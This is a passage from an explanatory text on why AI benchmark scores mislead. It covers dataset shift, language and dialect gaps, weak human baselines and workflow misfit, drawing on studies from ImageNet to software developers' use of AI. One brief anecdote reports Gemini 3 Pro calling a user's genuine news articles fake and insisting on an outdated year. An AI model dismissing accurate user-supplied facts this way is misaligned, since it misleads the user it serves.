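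$$L_{S'}-L_S = (L_D-L_S) + (L_{D'}-L_D) + (L_{S'}-L_{D'})$$

The first part comes from years of adjusting models to one test set, the second from dataset shift, and the third from luck in drawing the new sample. With 10,000 photographs, luck accounts for about one point either way.

Recht and colleagues concluded that most of the drop came from a slightly harder set of photographs, although many people had suspected that models had been adjusted to the old test. If adjustment had been the main cause, later models would have gained little on the new photographs, because their progress would have been specific to the old ones. Instead, each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. The ranking also hardly changed, with the top model on the old test coming third on the new one and the fourth coming first. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that adjustment may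 still have lowered every model's score on the new test by the same amount.

They showed how sensitive the scores were by choosing photographs from the same pool in three ways. When they matched the new photographs to the old ones by how many workers had selected each, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the old test. It was 3.2 points lower when they required at least 70% of workers to have selected each photograph, and 2.1 points higher when they took the photographs that the most workers had selected. All three sets had correct labels, yet the accuracy gap between the easiest and hardest sets was about as large as the range across all the networks developed after AlexNet.

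In 2020 Engstrom and colleagues found a statistical reason for much of the original drop. Recht and colleagues had estimated each photograph's selection rate from about ten workers, and some photographs in the pool had high estimates only by luck. The matched set therefore contained harder photographs than intended. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. The correction supports the view that the new test was harder, and it makes the models look less fragile than the full 11.7-point drop did.

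For choosing a system, the ranking was much more reliable than the score. The comparison of Epic's two model versions also fits this pattern. The newer version outperformed the older one at all four sites, although its AUROC varied by 0.10 across those sites. Neither result guarantees that a ranking will hold under a larger change, such as a different task.

### Broad training and the example of CLIP

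Developers do not fit a language model to one hospital or one collection of photographs, and many of its benchmarks have no matching training set. Its score should therefore benefit less from test data that resembles the training data, an advantage that ImageNet networks and Epic's first model lost on new data.

OpenAI's CLIP, a model of images and text, provided early evidence for this argument in 2021. Radford and colleagues trained it to match 400 million images from the internet with their captions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog", so it doesn't need ImageNet's training photographs. It scored 76.2% on the original ImageNet test, the same as ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet.

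On Recht and colleagues' new photographs, ResNet-101 scored 64.3%, almost exactly what their formula predicts from its ImageNet score. CLIP scored 70.1%, a drop about half as large. On sketches of the same kinds of object, ResNet-101 scored 25.2% and CLIP 60.2%. Radford and colleagues also trained a classifier on top of CLIP using ImageNet's training photographs. This raised CLIP's ImageNet score by about nine points but slightly lowered its average accuracy on the shifted tests, so the gains from tuning on one dataset were again mostly specific to that dataset.

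CLIP differed from earlier networks in its data, its use of captions and its training method, so any of these could have made it robust. Fang and colleagues varied them separately in 2022 and found that the diversity of the training data explained most of the robustness, while captions contributed little. Later, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed drawings and other artistic images from a large web dataset and trained CLIP models on the remaining natural photographs. These models did much worse on drawings. Drawings are new to a model trained only on photographs, but they are common on the web, and much of CLIP's apparent ability to cope with new kinds of image came from having seen those kinds in training.

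If language models are similar, broad training reduces shift mainly because the training data covers more kinds of material. The models should then do noticeably worse on material that is rare in or absent from that data.

### Languages, recent events and private code

Languages with little text on the web are an obvious place to look for lower scores. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported results on professionally translated versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. GPT-5 scored about 91% in Spanish and 81% in Yoruba, a language with tens of millions of speakers in West Africa. *MMLU-ProX* (2025), a harder exam in 29 languages, found gaps of up to 24 percentage points between languages. Each exam uses the same questions in every language, so apart from translation errors, the gaps come from the language and not from the difficulty of the subject matter.

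Translated exams can also miss a second kind of gap, because their questions mostly come from the English version and may not cover what people in Nigeria need to know. *Robustness in Large Language Models*, a survey by Kumar and Mishra (2025), reports that language models do consistently better on US datasets than on Chilean ones, and lists messages that mix languages as another source of trouble.

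Dialects cause similar problems within English. Lin and colleagues hired speakers of African American Vernacular English to rewrite more than 1,200 questions from standard tests of mathematics, logic and programming. This produced a nearly pure covariate shift, because the wording changed but the problems and their answers stayed the same. Almost all the models tested did worse on the rewritten questions.

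Events after a model's training cut-off, the date its training data end, produce concept shift. The correct answer to "Who is the prime minister?" may change, for example, while the model still gives the old one. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told Google's Gemini 3 Pro that the year was 2025. The model, whose training data ended earlier, rejected this and called the news articles he supplied fake. It accepted the date once he switched on its search tool. This was one conversation, but it shows that supplying new facts does not always correct an old answer, and that live search can do so.

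Private code can test a model on material it is unlikely to have seen. *SWE-Bench Pro*, which the data company Scale AI released in September 2025, tests whether models can fix problems in real software projects. Some of the projects are public, and others belong to start-ups that had never published their code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 solved about 23% of the public problems and 18% of the private ones, and GPT-5 solved about 23% and 15%. The gap is only weak evidence that models do worse on unseen code, because the private problems may have been harder. Newer models solve far more programming problems in general, so these percentages are poor guides to current ability.

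Private documents, at least short ones, are probably easier for a model than private code, because a user can paste in everything the model needs. An insurer's policy may be absent from the training data, but that data still contains the kind of English and legal phrases the policy uses. The model does worse when the meaning depends on something outside the document, such as a department's own abbreviations. Users also send incomplete messages, which few benchmarks contain.

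### What an average score hides

The gaps between languages fit the pattern of the face-verification example, in which only the proportions of the groups changed. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls this sub-population shift:

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,p_i(x,y)\;\longrightarrow\;\sum_i \beta_i\,p_i(x,y)$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the distribution of the data within group *i*, and α<sub>i</sub> and β<sub>i</sub> are the group's shares of the test data and of the data met in use. If a model's accuracy in group *i* is *a<sub>i</sub>*, its average test score is the sum of α<sub>i</sub>*a<sub>i</sub>* over all groups. A person whose requests all belong to group *i* gets accuracy *a<sub>i</sub>*, whatever the average is. GPT-5's average score over many languages would overstate its accuracy for someone who writes only in Yoruba.

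Mondal and Bhardwaj call this kind of failure "distributional concealment", and the sepsis data contain a clear example. Dutta and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.89 for one definition of sepsis across everyone who came to the hospitals. More than two thirds were emergency patients who went home without being admitted, and hardly any of them had sepsis. Patients admitted through the emergency department made up about three quarters of the sepsis cases, and among them the AUROC was only 0.75. Much of the higher figure came from distinguishing very ill patients from those well enough to go home, which doctors can do with little help.

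Gaps in coverage can close, which is the best objection to treating uneven coverage as a lasting weakness. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored a little over 60% on the Yoruba exam, so Yoruba scores rose about 20 points in little more than a year, while Spanish scores had much less room to rise. Recht and colleagues found a weaker version of the same effect, in which better ImageNet models lost less accuracy on the new photographs. For languages and dialects, shift may therefore be largely a delay, with Yoruba speakers getting in 2025 roughly the performance that speakers of larger languages had somewhat earlier.

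A larger training run on public text cannot include recent events or private files. But users can supply them in a message or through a search tool, which was impossible with a fixed image classifier or the first Epic model. Whether users supply this information then matters as much as what the model learned.

Broad training has thus made it less likely that a system will work at its developers' hospital and do badly at most others. Failures are now more concentrated in particular groups of users, which may be too small to affect an average score. They are also hard for outsiders to predict, because the companies that sell language models do not publish their training data. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) uses the category "assumed shift" for studies that fit none of its main types, and much testing of commercial models has to start from a similar assumption. A clinic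 that serves Yoruba speakers can't look up how much Yoruba medical text a model was trained on, so it has to test the model on its own patients' questions, with someone who knows the right answers.

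## Weak human baselines behind claims of human-level performance

A clinic that tests a model on its own patients' questions learns how often the model is right. The clinic also needs a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same task, to learn whether the model does better than people.

A weak baseline makes a system look better than it is without changing the system. Suppose a program reads 96% of handwritten cheques correctly, and its developer reports that people manage 94%. Those people were tired students, and practised bank clerks manage 98%. If *M* is the program's accuracy, *H* the accuracy of suitable people and *b* the amount by which the test understated it, the program's apparent lead is

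$$M-(H-b)=(M-H)+b$$

Here that is −2 + 4, or two points. When somebody retests with clerks, the program still reads 96% of cheques, and only the claim that it outperforms people is wrong. A weak baseline can't make a program less accurate in use, as a shortcut or a dataset shift does, but it may lead a bank to dismiss its clerks.

### What a fair baseline needs

- **Suitable people.** *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That suits a claim about people in general, while a claim about lawyers needs lawyers.
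- **Enough of them.** People differ, so the average of three or four may be far from the average of their profession.
- **The same information, tools and time.** The people should get the instructions and reference material that the system gets, and long enough to use them, unlike SQuAD's hurried crowdworkers.
- **A reason to try.** A contractor who earns the same for giving up after an hour will sometimes give up.
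- **The same scoring.** The people and the system should face the same answer key or the same judges.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what models can do in chemistry and biology, asks developers to publish most of these details, including how they recruited participants and what resources the participants were allowed to use.

### The dispute over machine translation

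*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) claimed that a Microsoft system had reached parity with professional translators. Bilingual crowdworkers saw one Chinese sentence and one English version at a time, and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. The best system averaged 69.0 and a professional translation 68.5. The difference was not statistically significant, which met the team's definition of human parity.

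Hassan and colleagues took some care over their baseline. They could have claimed a lead of almost seven points over the test set's existing human translation, which scored only 62.1. Instead, they paid for a new translation and hid it from the system's developers. They also warned that the result might not hold for other languages or subjects.

Their definition was a bigger problem, because a machine can meet it more easily in a poor test than in a good one. Suppose judges who pay attention prefer the human version 60% of the time. Over 200 comparisons the standard error is about 3.5 points, so a 60–40 split is clearly different from a tie. If half the answers are guesses, the expected split shrinks to 55–45, which 200 comparisons can't reliably distinguish from a tie, so the machine could "reach parity" because the judges were careless.

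Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, gave the same translations to professional translators and asked which version was more accurate. On single sentences, they chose the machine's version 50% of the time and the human one 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. On whole articles, they chose the machine's 37% of the time and the human one 52%, a statistically significant difference. The system translated each sentence separately, and in one six-sentence article it gave the same app three different English names. A judge who sees only one of those sentences can't see the inconsistency. The professionals overturned the accuracy result only when they judged whole articles. When they saw only the English and judged how well it read, they preferred the human version even on single sentences.

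Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found that half of the "Chinese" source sentences came from English news that had been translated into Chinese for the test set. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, so it is probably easier to translate again. On text originally written in Chinese, the five evaluators ranked the human translation significantly higher than the machine's. On the rest, they ranked the machine slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. Toral and colleagues also found evidence against parity in Microsoft's own crowdsourced scores, where the human translation led by about 5 points out of 100 on the originally Chinese sentences.

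A later joint study, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), shows that the result of a parity test can depend heavily on which human translation is used. It added a second professional translation, which an editor had revised heavily to make the English fluent. When translators judged whole articles for accuracy, they preferred the first human version to the machine's by 52% to 37%, but the second by only 50% to 41%, which was not statistically significant. The gap between the two human versions was wider, with 64% preferring the first and 27% the second. One of the researchers also checked 150 sentences without knowing where each version came from, and found at least one error in 81 sentences of the first human version, 103 of the second and 118 of the machine's.

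These retests were small, with four or five judges in each comparison and one person counting the errors, but evidence from another language pair supports them. An English-to-Czech system that had outscored human translation at a 2018 competition clearly lost to it in 2019, when the organisers used only original source texts and let judges see the surrounding document. The dispute did not make Microsoft's system less useful. It scored 69.0 in the original test, compared with 54.1 for Google Translate, and nothing in the retests cast doubt on that lead.

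### CheXNet and its four radiologists

CheXNet is a network that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. In 2017, a Stanford team led by Pranav Rajpurkar, who had also led the work on SQuAD, reported that it outperformed the average radiologist. The baseline was four radiologists who each labelled the same 420 X-rays. Their average F1 was 0.387, compared with 0.435 for CheXNet, but the best of the four scored 0.442.

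The developers found the network's lead statistically significant, but they estimated uncertainty by resampling only the X-rays, which doesn't account for chance in the choice of radiologists. The four radiologists' scores ranged from 0.356 to 0.442. If they are treated as a random sample of all radiologists, the standard 95% confidence interval for the profession's average extends about 0.06 either side of their average of 0.387. The network led by only 0.048, so four other radiologists might have matched or beaten its score on average.

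The radiologists and the network both saw only a single frontal view, with no patient history. The developers acknowledged that radiologists do worse without a history and that some diagnoses need a side view. The test fairly compared how well each read an isolated image, but not how well each diagnosed pneumonia, because radiologists in a hospital would have the history and know how to use it. The translation test had the same flaw, since a translator works from the whole article and the crowdworkers judged isolated sentences.

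People often leave out such details when they repeat a result. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* is otherwise sceptical about benchmarks, but it says that CheXNet has "greater accuracy than a panel of board-certified radiologists". The word "panel" suggests several doctors deciding together, but the developers averaged the scores of four people who worked alone.

### Baselines for language models

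When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had scored around the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, the test that qualifies lawyers in most US states. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, accepted the reported score of 298 out of 400 for this purpose and asked who the test-takers were. The exam takes place in February and July, and a figure near the 90th percentile matches the February results. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. The same score ranks lower in other groups:

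| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July test-takers | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| People taking it for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are approximate, because Martínez estimated them by assuming that scores follow a normal distribution, and his abstract gives the 48th percentile where the table has the 45th. The researchers who first gave GPT-4 the exam reject his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Even so, the choice of comparison group clearly matters, and someone deciding whether to consult GPT-4 or a lawyer would want the last row. These percentiles are out of date, since they describe a model from 2023.

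*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found a human baseline in only about a third. Wei and colleagues (2025) used a checklist to review 115 human baselines from evaluations of large models, and concluded that the usual methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support claims of superhuman performance. Broad training does not fix this, because the fault lies in how people run the tests. General models also make it harder to choose a baseline, since no single profession matches a test that covers law, medicine and physics.

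METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, uses human performance differently. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposes rating a model by its time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR has skilled people do software tasks against the clock, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to the model's successes:

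$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}$$

Here *t* is the time people need for a task, β is how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, that probability is one half.

Any error in the human times carries over to the horizon. If every task takes people half as long as METR estimates, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the growth rate is still right. If only the estimates for long tasks are too high, the newest models' horizons are overstated the most, because those are the models that complete long tasks, and progress looks faster than it is.

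Human times are also hardest to get for long tasks, because a professional needs at least a day to complete each one. METR (2026) reported in January 2026 that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the other 26. It put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. METR calculated the interval by resampling tasks and attempts, so it doesn't include errors in the human times, much as CheXNet's calculation didn't include the choice of radiologists.

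It isn't obvious whether errors in the human baseline make models look better or worse. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the results rest on a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the people it times are professionals with about five years' experience on average, but they come to each task as outsiders. In one of METR's early comparisons, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems. The horizons would be much shorter if they were measured against maintainers.

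Other choices make the horizons too short. *WeirdML Time Horizons* points out that METR allowed people to use language models on one group of research tasks, which would have made them faster. METR also calculates task times only from people who succeeded, and those who gave up might have needed longer. People often fail at long tasks too, so a model that completes 40% of them may match people even though it falls short of METR's 50% threshold. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing models with the human success rate at each task length. METR has played down that rate because its participants had little incentive to finish long tasks, which is one way a baseline can be weak.

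### Baselines in 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new METR results in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added tasks with much longer estimated human times to METR's suite, along with tasks that depend on judgement. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff considered none of the new evaluations that models designed useful. The second result would be more informative if we knew what share of human proposals the same staff would accept, because most first ideas for an evaluation may be poor.

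*CogArena* (October 2026), a benchmark that gives models behavioural experiments designed for people, takes most of its human baselines from published studies. The researchers calculated 24 of the 31 baselines from the original participants' data, but those participants did different versions of the tasks. In the visual recognition task, the new images are probably easier than the original photographs, so people would probably beat the baseline and the models' scores look too good. The researchers say the scores don't compare models with people on the same platform, and they plan to make that comparison.

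RadLE 2.0, the radiology test on which doctors still outscored the best model, is closer to an ideal comparison because both faced the same cases. A model can also win such a comparison, and then the objection that the human baseline was weak is no longer convincing. A weak baseline adds a fixed amount to a model's apparent lead, so a model that improves enough will beat strong baselines too. Microsoft's speech recogniser was 0.7 percentage points behind IBM's best transcriber, and a modest improvement would have made the disputed claim of human-level performance true.

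### What people would do without the tool

Even a strong expert baseline may be the wrong comparison for a user. Suppose a tenant wants to know whether her landlord can keep her deposit. On a fair test, a model answers such questions correctly 92% of the time and housing lawyers 88%. But she can't afford a lawyer, and without the model she would use a search engine. Tenants who do that get the right answer 60% of the time, so the model has to beat 60% when tenants type the questions themselves.

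Measuring how much a model helps people requires a control group of similar people who do the same task without it. The benefit is how much better people do with the model than the control group does, regardless of how the model or an expert scores alone. For example, a model might beat lawyers at interpreting leases, but tenants using it might leave out a decisive clause, misread the reply and get only 58% right, slightly worse than they would do without it. A weaker model that scores 80% on its own, below the lawyers, might prompt them for the missing clause and bring them to 72%, much better than they would do without it.

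Researchers should randomly assign who gets the tool. If tenants chose for themselves, the more confident ones might pick it, and they would do better even without it. The control group should also have whatever people would otherwise use, as in an Oxford trial of medical advice, where the control group could use any source they liked. Tenants with no search engine would do worse than 60%, which would make the model look more useful than it is. A control group is a human baseline, so it needs enough people, the same scoring and a reason to try, just as a group of experts does.

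Experts who will use a tool can also be tested with and without it. Mousa describes a 2004 study in which 20 breast-screening specialists read mammograms with a computer marking suspicious areas, while another group read the same films without it. The specialists with the computer found barely half of the cancers, compared with 68% for those without it. Many seem to have assumed that an unmarked film was healthy. The researchers deliberately included many cancers that the software marked wrongly or not at all, so the study shows how much the software's mistakes can mislead a specialist, but not how it affects detection in routine screening.

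## Accurate tools that do not fit the work

Workflow misfit occurs when a program's output is accurate but does not suit the work around it. Such a program can do well on the right data, beat a fair human baseline and still save nobody any time. For example, an insurer's program might read claim forms correctly but deliver its results a day after the clerks have settled the claims.

Output can arrive too late, as it does at the insurer, or take so long to check that people might as well do the task themselves. A program can repeat a step that a person still has to do by law. It can also speed up a step that was not delaying the rest of the work.

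One way to tell misfit from inaccuracy is to ask which problems would remain if the tool never made a mistake. A flawless tool would end a hospital's missed diagnoses but leave its internet connection slow. The need for checking comes partly from inaccuracy and partly from misfit. People check because tools make errors, but they will keep checking an excellent tool until they have good evidence that they can stop, and in some jobs the rules don't let them stop.

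### How much time a faster task saves

Suppose a clerk works 40 hours a week and spends 12 of them, or 30%, writing letters. A program that makes her twice as fast at letters saves her six hours, or 15% of her working time. If she spends two hours a week checking the program's drafts, the saving falls to 10%, and if she spends six hours checking, she saves nothing.

In general, if a task takes up a share *p* of the job, the tool makes it *s* times as fast, and checking adds a share *c* of the original working time, then

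$$\text{time saved} = p\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)-c$$

Even a program that wrote every letter instantly could save this clerk at most 30% of her time.

Customers may see no improvement even when the clerks do save time. Suppose a manager has to approve every letter and can approve 50 a day. If the clerks used to draft 50 a day and now draft 80, customers still get 50, and the pile on the manager's desk grows by 30 a day. Each letter then takes longer to reach its customer.

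Both limits apply in radiology. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which staff radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent more time on supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors and teaching. By the formula, software that doubled their reading speed would save 18% of their time, minus any time spent checking its output. The saving would be larger for radiologists who work from home and read scans all day.

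Legal duties reduce the saving further. Most radiology software in the United States is assistive, meaning a licensed doctor must still read the scan and sign the report, so the program duplicates the doctor's reading. Mousa adds that malpractice insurers often cover only readings a doctor has reviewed. IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease, is one of the few programs allowed to work without a doctor. Its maker agreed to pay for damage from wrong results if the clinic follows the instructions on the label. Without such an arrangement, a clinic would have had good reason to keep a doctor involved even if the program were never wrong.

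Radiologists' full schedules are not evidence against the software, because people can use saved time to do more of the same work. When one Vancouver hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists became 27% more productive on plain X-rays and 98% more productive on CT scans. Americans also began having many more scans in those years. The extra scans are a benefit if patients need them.

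### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if nobody catches the damage early. Thailand has about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and usually emailed the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that results typically took one or two weeks. Google had a program that could in principle produce a result in less than ten minutes.

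Over eight months, the team regularly visited 11 clinics that were trying the program, watched the nurses at work and interviewed them. The nurses often took the photographs in poor light, and the program rejected more than a fifth of the images. A patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse thought the eye looked healthy. The program ran on remote computers, so the nurses had to upload each photograph over the clinic's internet connection. One nurse said patients had been waiting since six in the morning and the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

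*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* tested the program in Thailand's national screening programme and measured an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening disease, in a study of 7,651 patients. Accuracy can be high even when a program misses many cases, if most patients don't have the disease, but this figure gives no sign of a collapse. The evidence therefore doesn't support the common account of an AI system that was accurate in the laboratory and inaccurate in the clinic.

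Dataset shift was part of the problem, because the developers had trained the program on high-quality scans and the clinics produced darker ones. The developers had chosen to have the program reject poor images, which prevented some wrong answers but caused delays and extra journeys. How much a rejection inconvenienced patients depended on the clinic. It adds only a few minutes if a specialist works in the same building, but some of these patients had no car and could not easily take time off work.

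The team solved the problem of patients' journeys by changing the procedure, without needing a better model. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that specialists began reviewing rejected images alongside the patient's records, and patients were no longer referred automatically. This took some of the specialists' scarce time. When the program worked well, a nurse could already identify a positive case on the spot and refer the patient sooner. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* reports that the program has screened more than 200,000 patients worldwide. That figure is the company's own and measures use, not health, but clinics evidently found ways to work with the program.

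### Computer-aided mammography

Computer-aided detection was used for much longer in the United States, with less benefit. The software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and a radiologist decides what to do about them. The Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998, after promising tests on selected sets of mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, then began to pay extra for its use. Radiologists used the software for less than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001, and by 2008 they used it for 74% of those in the Medicare population.

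Two large studies measured what happened to patients. Researchers first followed 43 facilities from 1998 to 2002 and compared results at seven of them before and after they adopted the software. A later team compared more than 600,000 digital mammograms that radiologists had read with or without the software between 2003 and 2009.

| Measure | Seven adopters, before | Seven adopters, after | Later study, without software | Later study, with software |
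|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that radiologists caught | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Share of women without cancer whom they correctly cleared | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Neither difference in the share of cancers caught was statistically significant. The share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared fell by three percentage points, a statistically significant drop that means about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 such women. Biopsies at the seven facilities rose by about a fifth.

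Much of the trouble came from the number of marks. The software placed up to four on an average mammogram, and in screening it made nearly 2,000 false marks for every one that pointed to a cancer. Radiologists had to dismiss almost every mark without dismissing the rare one that mattered. Mammography is therefore only partly an example of workflow misfit. The software could mark a large share of the cancers in a test set, which is what its supporters meant by accuracy, but a tool with so many false alarms isn't accurate in the ordinary sense.

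The software may also have made some radiologists less careful, as it seems to have done with the specialists who treated an unmarked film as healthy. In the later study, 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. The researchers advised caution about this comparison because it covered only a subgroup of the radiologists. They also said the whole study was limited because clinics may have used the software on the harder cases.

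The early tests may have been a poor guide to how radiologists would behave with patients. Mousa mentions a study of 27 mammogram readers that found essentially no correlation between their accuracy on a standard test set and their accuracy in practice. She also cites research in which a second human reader found more cancers with slightly fewer recalls, while the software led to more recalls without helping to find more cancers.

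The later team estimated that the software cost more than $400 million a year. Medicare stopped paying extra for it in 2018. Trials of newer software have since gone better, so the old results are evidence about a particular product and way of using it, and don't show that computers can't help radiologists.

### Why a better adviser may not help a professional

Doctors can gain little from the advice of a program that is more accurate than they are. Bean, Payne and colleagues summarise two experiments that found this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists AI advice on chest X-rays. The radiologists did no better with the advice than without it, and the AI alone did better. In 2024 Goh and colleagues gave doctors a language model to help with diagnosis problems. These doctors did only marginally better than doctors without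 it, and the model alone did better than either group. Models have improved greatly since then, but the second result matters here because the doctors could talk to the tool in ordinary English.

A little arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose a doctor is right in 75% of cases and a program in 90%, and their errors are independent. The doctor is wrong and the program right in 22.5% of cases, and the reverse is true in 7.5%. Let *a* be the share of the first group in which she accepts the program's answer, and *b* the share of the second. Her accuracy with the program is then

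$$75\% + 22.5\%\times a - 7.5\%\times b$$

If she always gives way, *a* and *b* are both 1 and she reaches 90%, but her own opinion makes no difference. If she gives way in one disagreement out of ten, whoever is right, she reaches only 76.5%. She can beat the program if she can tell when to trust it. With *a* at 0.9 and *b* at 0.2, she is right almost 94% of the time.

A doctor who rarely defers to a program gains very little from a more accurate one. If the program were always right, a doctor who still deferred to it only one time in ten would reach 77.5%. She would need a reason to trust it more, such as a record of its past answers on her own patients. But trusting it more can lead her into error when it is wrong. According to a 2011 review that Mousa cites, clinicians who received incorrect computer guidance were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than clinicians without it.

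In a prepared diagnosis problem, somebody has already decided which facts to write down. On a ward, a doctor has to get those facts from a patient who may be confused or frightened. A program's success on written cases doesn't show that it can do this, so these experiments don't justify leaving out the doctor.

### What happened when software developers used AI

Software development is a good place to look for misfit between language models and the work they are used for, because developers adopted the models early and companies keep detailed records. The results also changed quickly. In 2025 METR published a trial with 16 experienced developers who worked on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to make them about 24% faster,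 and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools and reported in early 2026 that the design no longer worked properly. The new estimates leaned towards a speed-up, but many developers did not want to work without AI and held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most. METR therefore thought its figures probably understated the benefit. The 19% slowdown was measured among experts using early-2025 tools on mature projects, and it is a poor estimate of AI's effect on developers now.

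*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a better picture of what happens after people get faster. It analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues normally review before anyone merges it. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer.

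The company met its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Not all of this increase was due to AI, since other things changed at the company over the same period. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, relative to other developers at the company in the same month, and their main estimate is a 46% increase. Developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

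The extra changes seem to have been real work. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

The strain appeared in code review. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

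The share of pull requests that human reviewers commented on fell from 39% to 21%, but there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so they commented on about two thirds more than before. They still couldn't keep up with the growth. The insurance example had the same bottleneck, but instead of letting work pile up as it did on the manager's desk, this company let more changes through that were approved without comment or reviewed only by a program.

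It is hard to say whether that did any harm. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, which is mild evidence that the code had not suddenly got worse. He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and is a weak guide to how easy the code will be to maintain. They also treat the company as an unusually favourable case, because it put no limit on what developers could spend on AI tools.

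The gain also depended on the code. Starting to use AI raised developers' output by about 44% in projects the company had created since 2022. In older projects the estimate was 12%, which was not statistically significant. Newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not be the reason. But the pattern fits METR's first trial, in which developers worked on large, established projects where good changes require a lot of unwritten knowledge.

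Companies can also use AI to try to relieve the reviewers. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) examines GitHub's Copilot Reviewer, which comments on pull requests automatically. At any given moment, an open pull request from a person was about 4% more likely to be merged if Copilot had reviewed it, and one from a bot was about 21% less likely. A 4% effect would do little for a reviewer whose load has doubled. The lower figure for bots may reflect worse code, so it isn't evidence that the automatic review slowed merging.

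In open-source projects, where no employer insists on a review, people sometimes skip it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review. About two thirds came from contributors who did not own any of the code in question. Skipping the review saves time until the program stops working and someone has to find out why.

### What plain language fixes and what it leaves

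A language model avoids much of the misfit caused by equipment and fixed formats. The program in the Thai clinics took one kind of photograph and gave one kind of result, so a nurse whose photograph was too dark had no other way to use it. A person who gets a poor answer from a general assistant can describe the problem differently, ask for a shorter answer, or give up and do the task another way. They also don't need engineers to integrate it with other systems, as Netflix would have needed for its prize-winning blend. Someone who uses a model to plan a holiday doesn't have to fit it into a process with reviewers, managers or queues.

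Users can also choose to use the tool only where it suits them. That choice spoilt METR's second experiment, but in ordinary work it is an advantage, provided people know where the tool helps. Plain language makes a tool easier to operate, but users still have to judge when to believe the answer. The developers in METR's first trial could ignore the AI whenever they liked, yet they lost time while believing they had saved it. The doctors in Goh's study could ask the model anything and gained very little.

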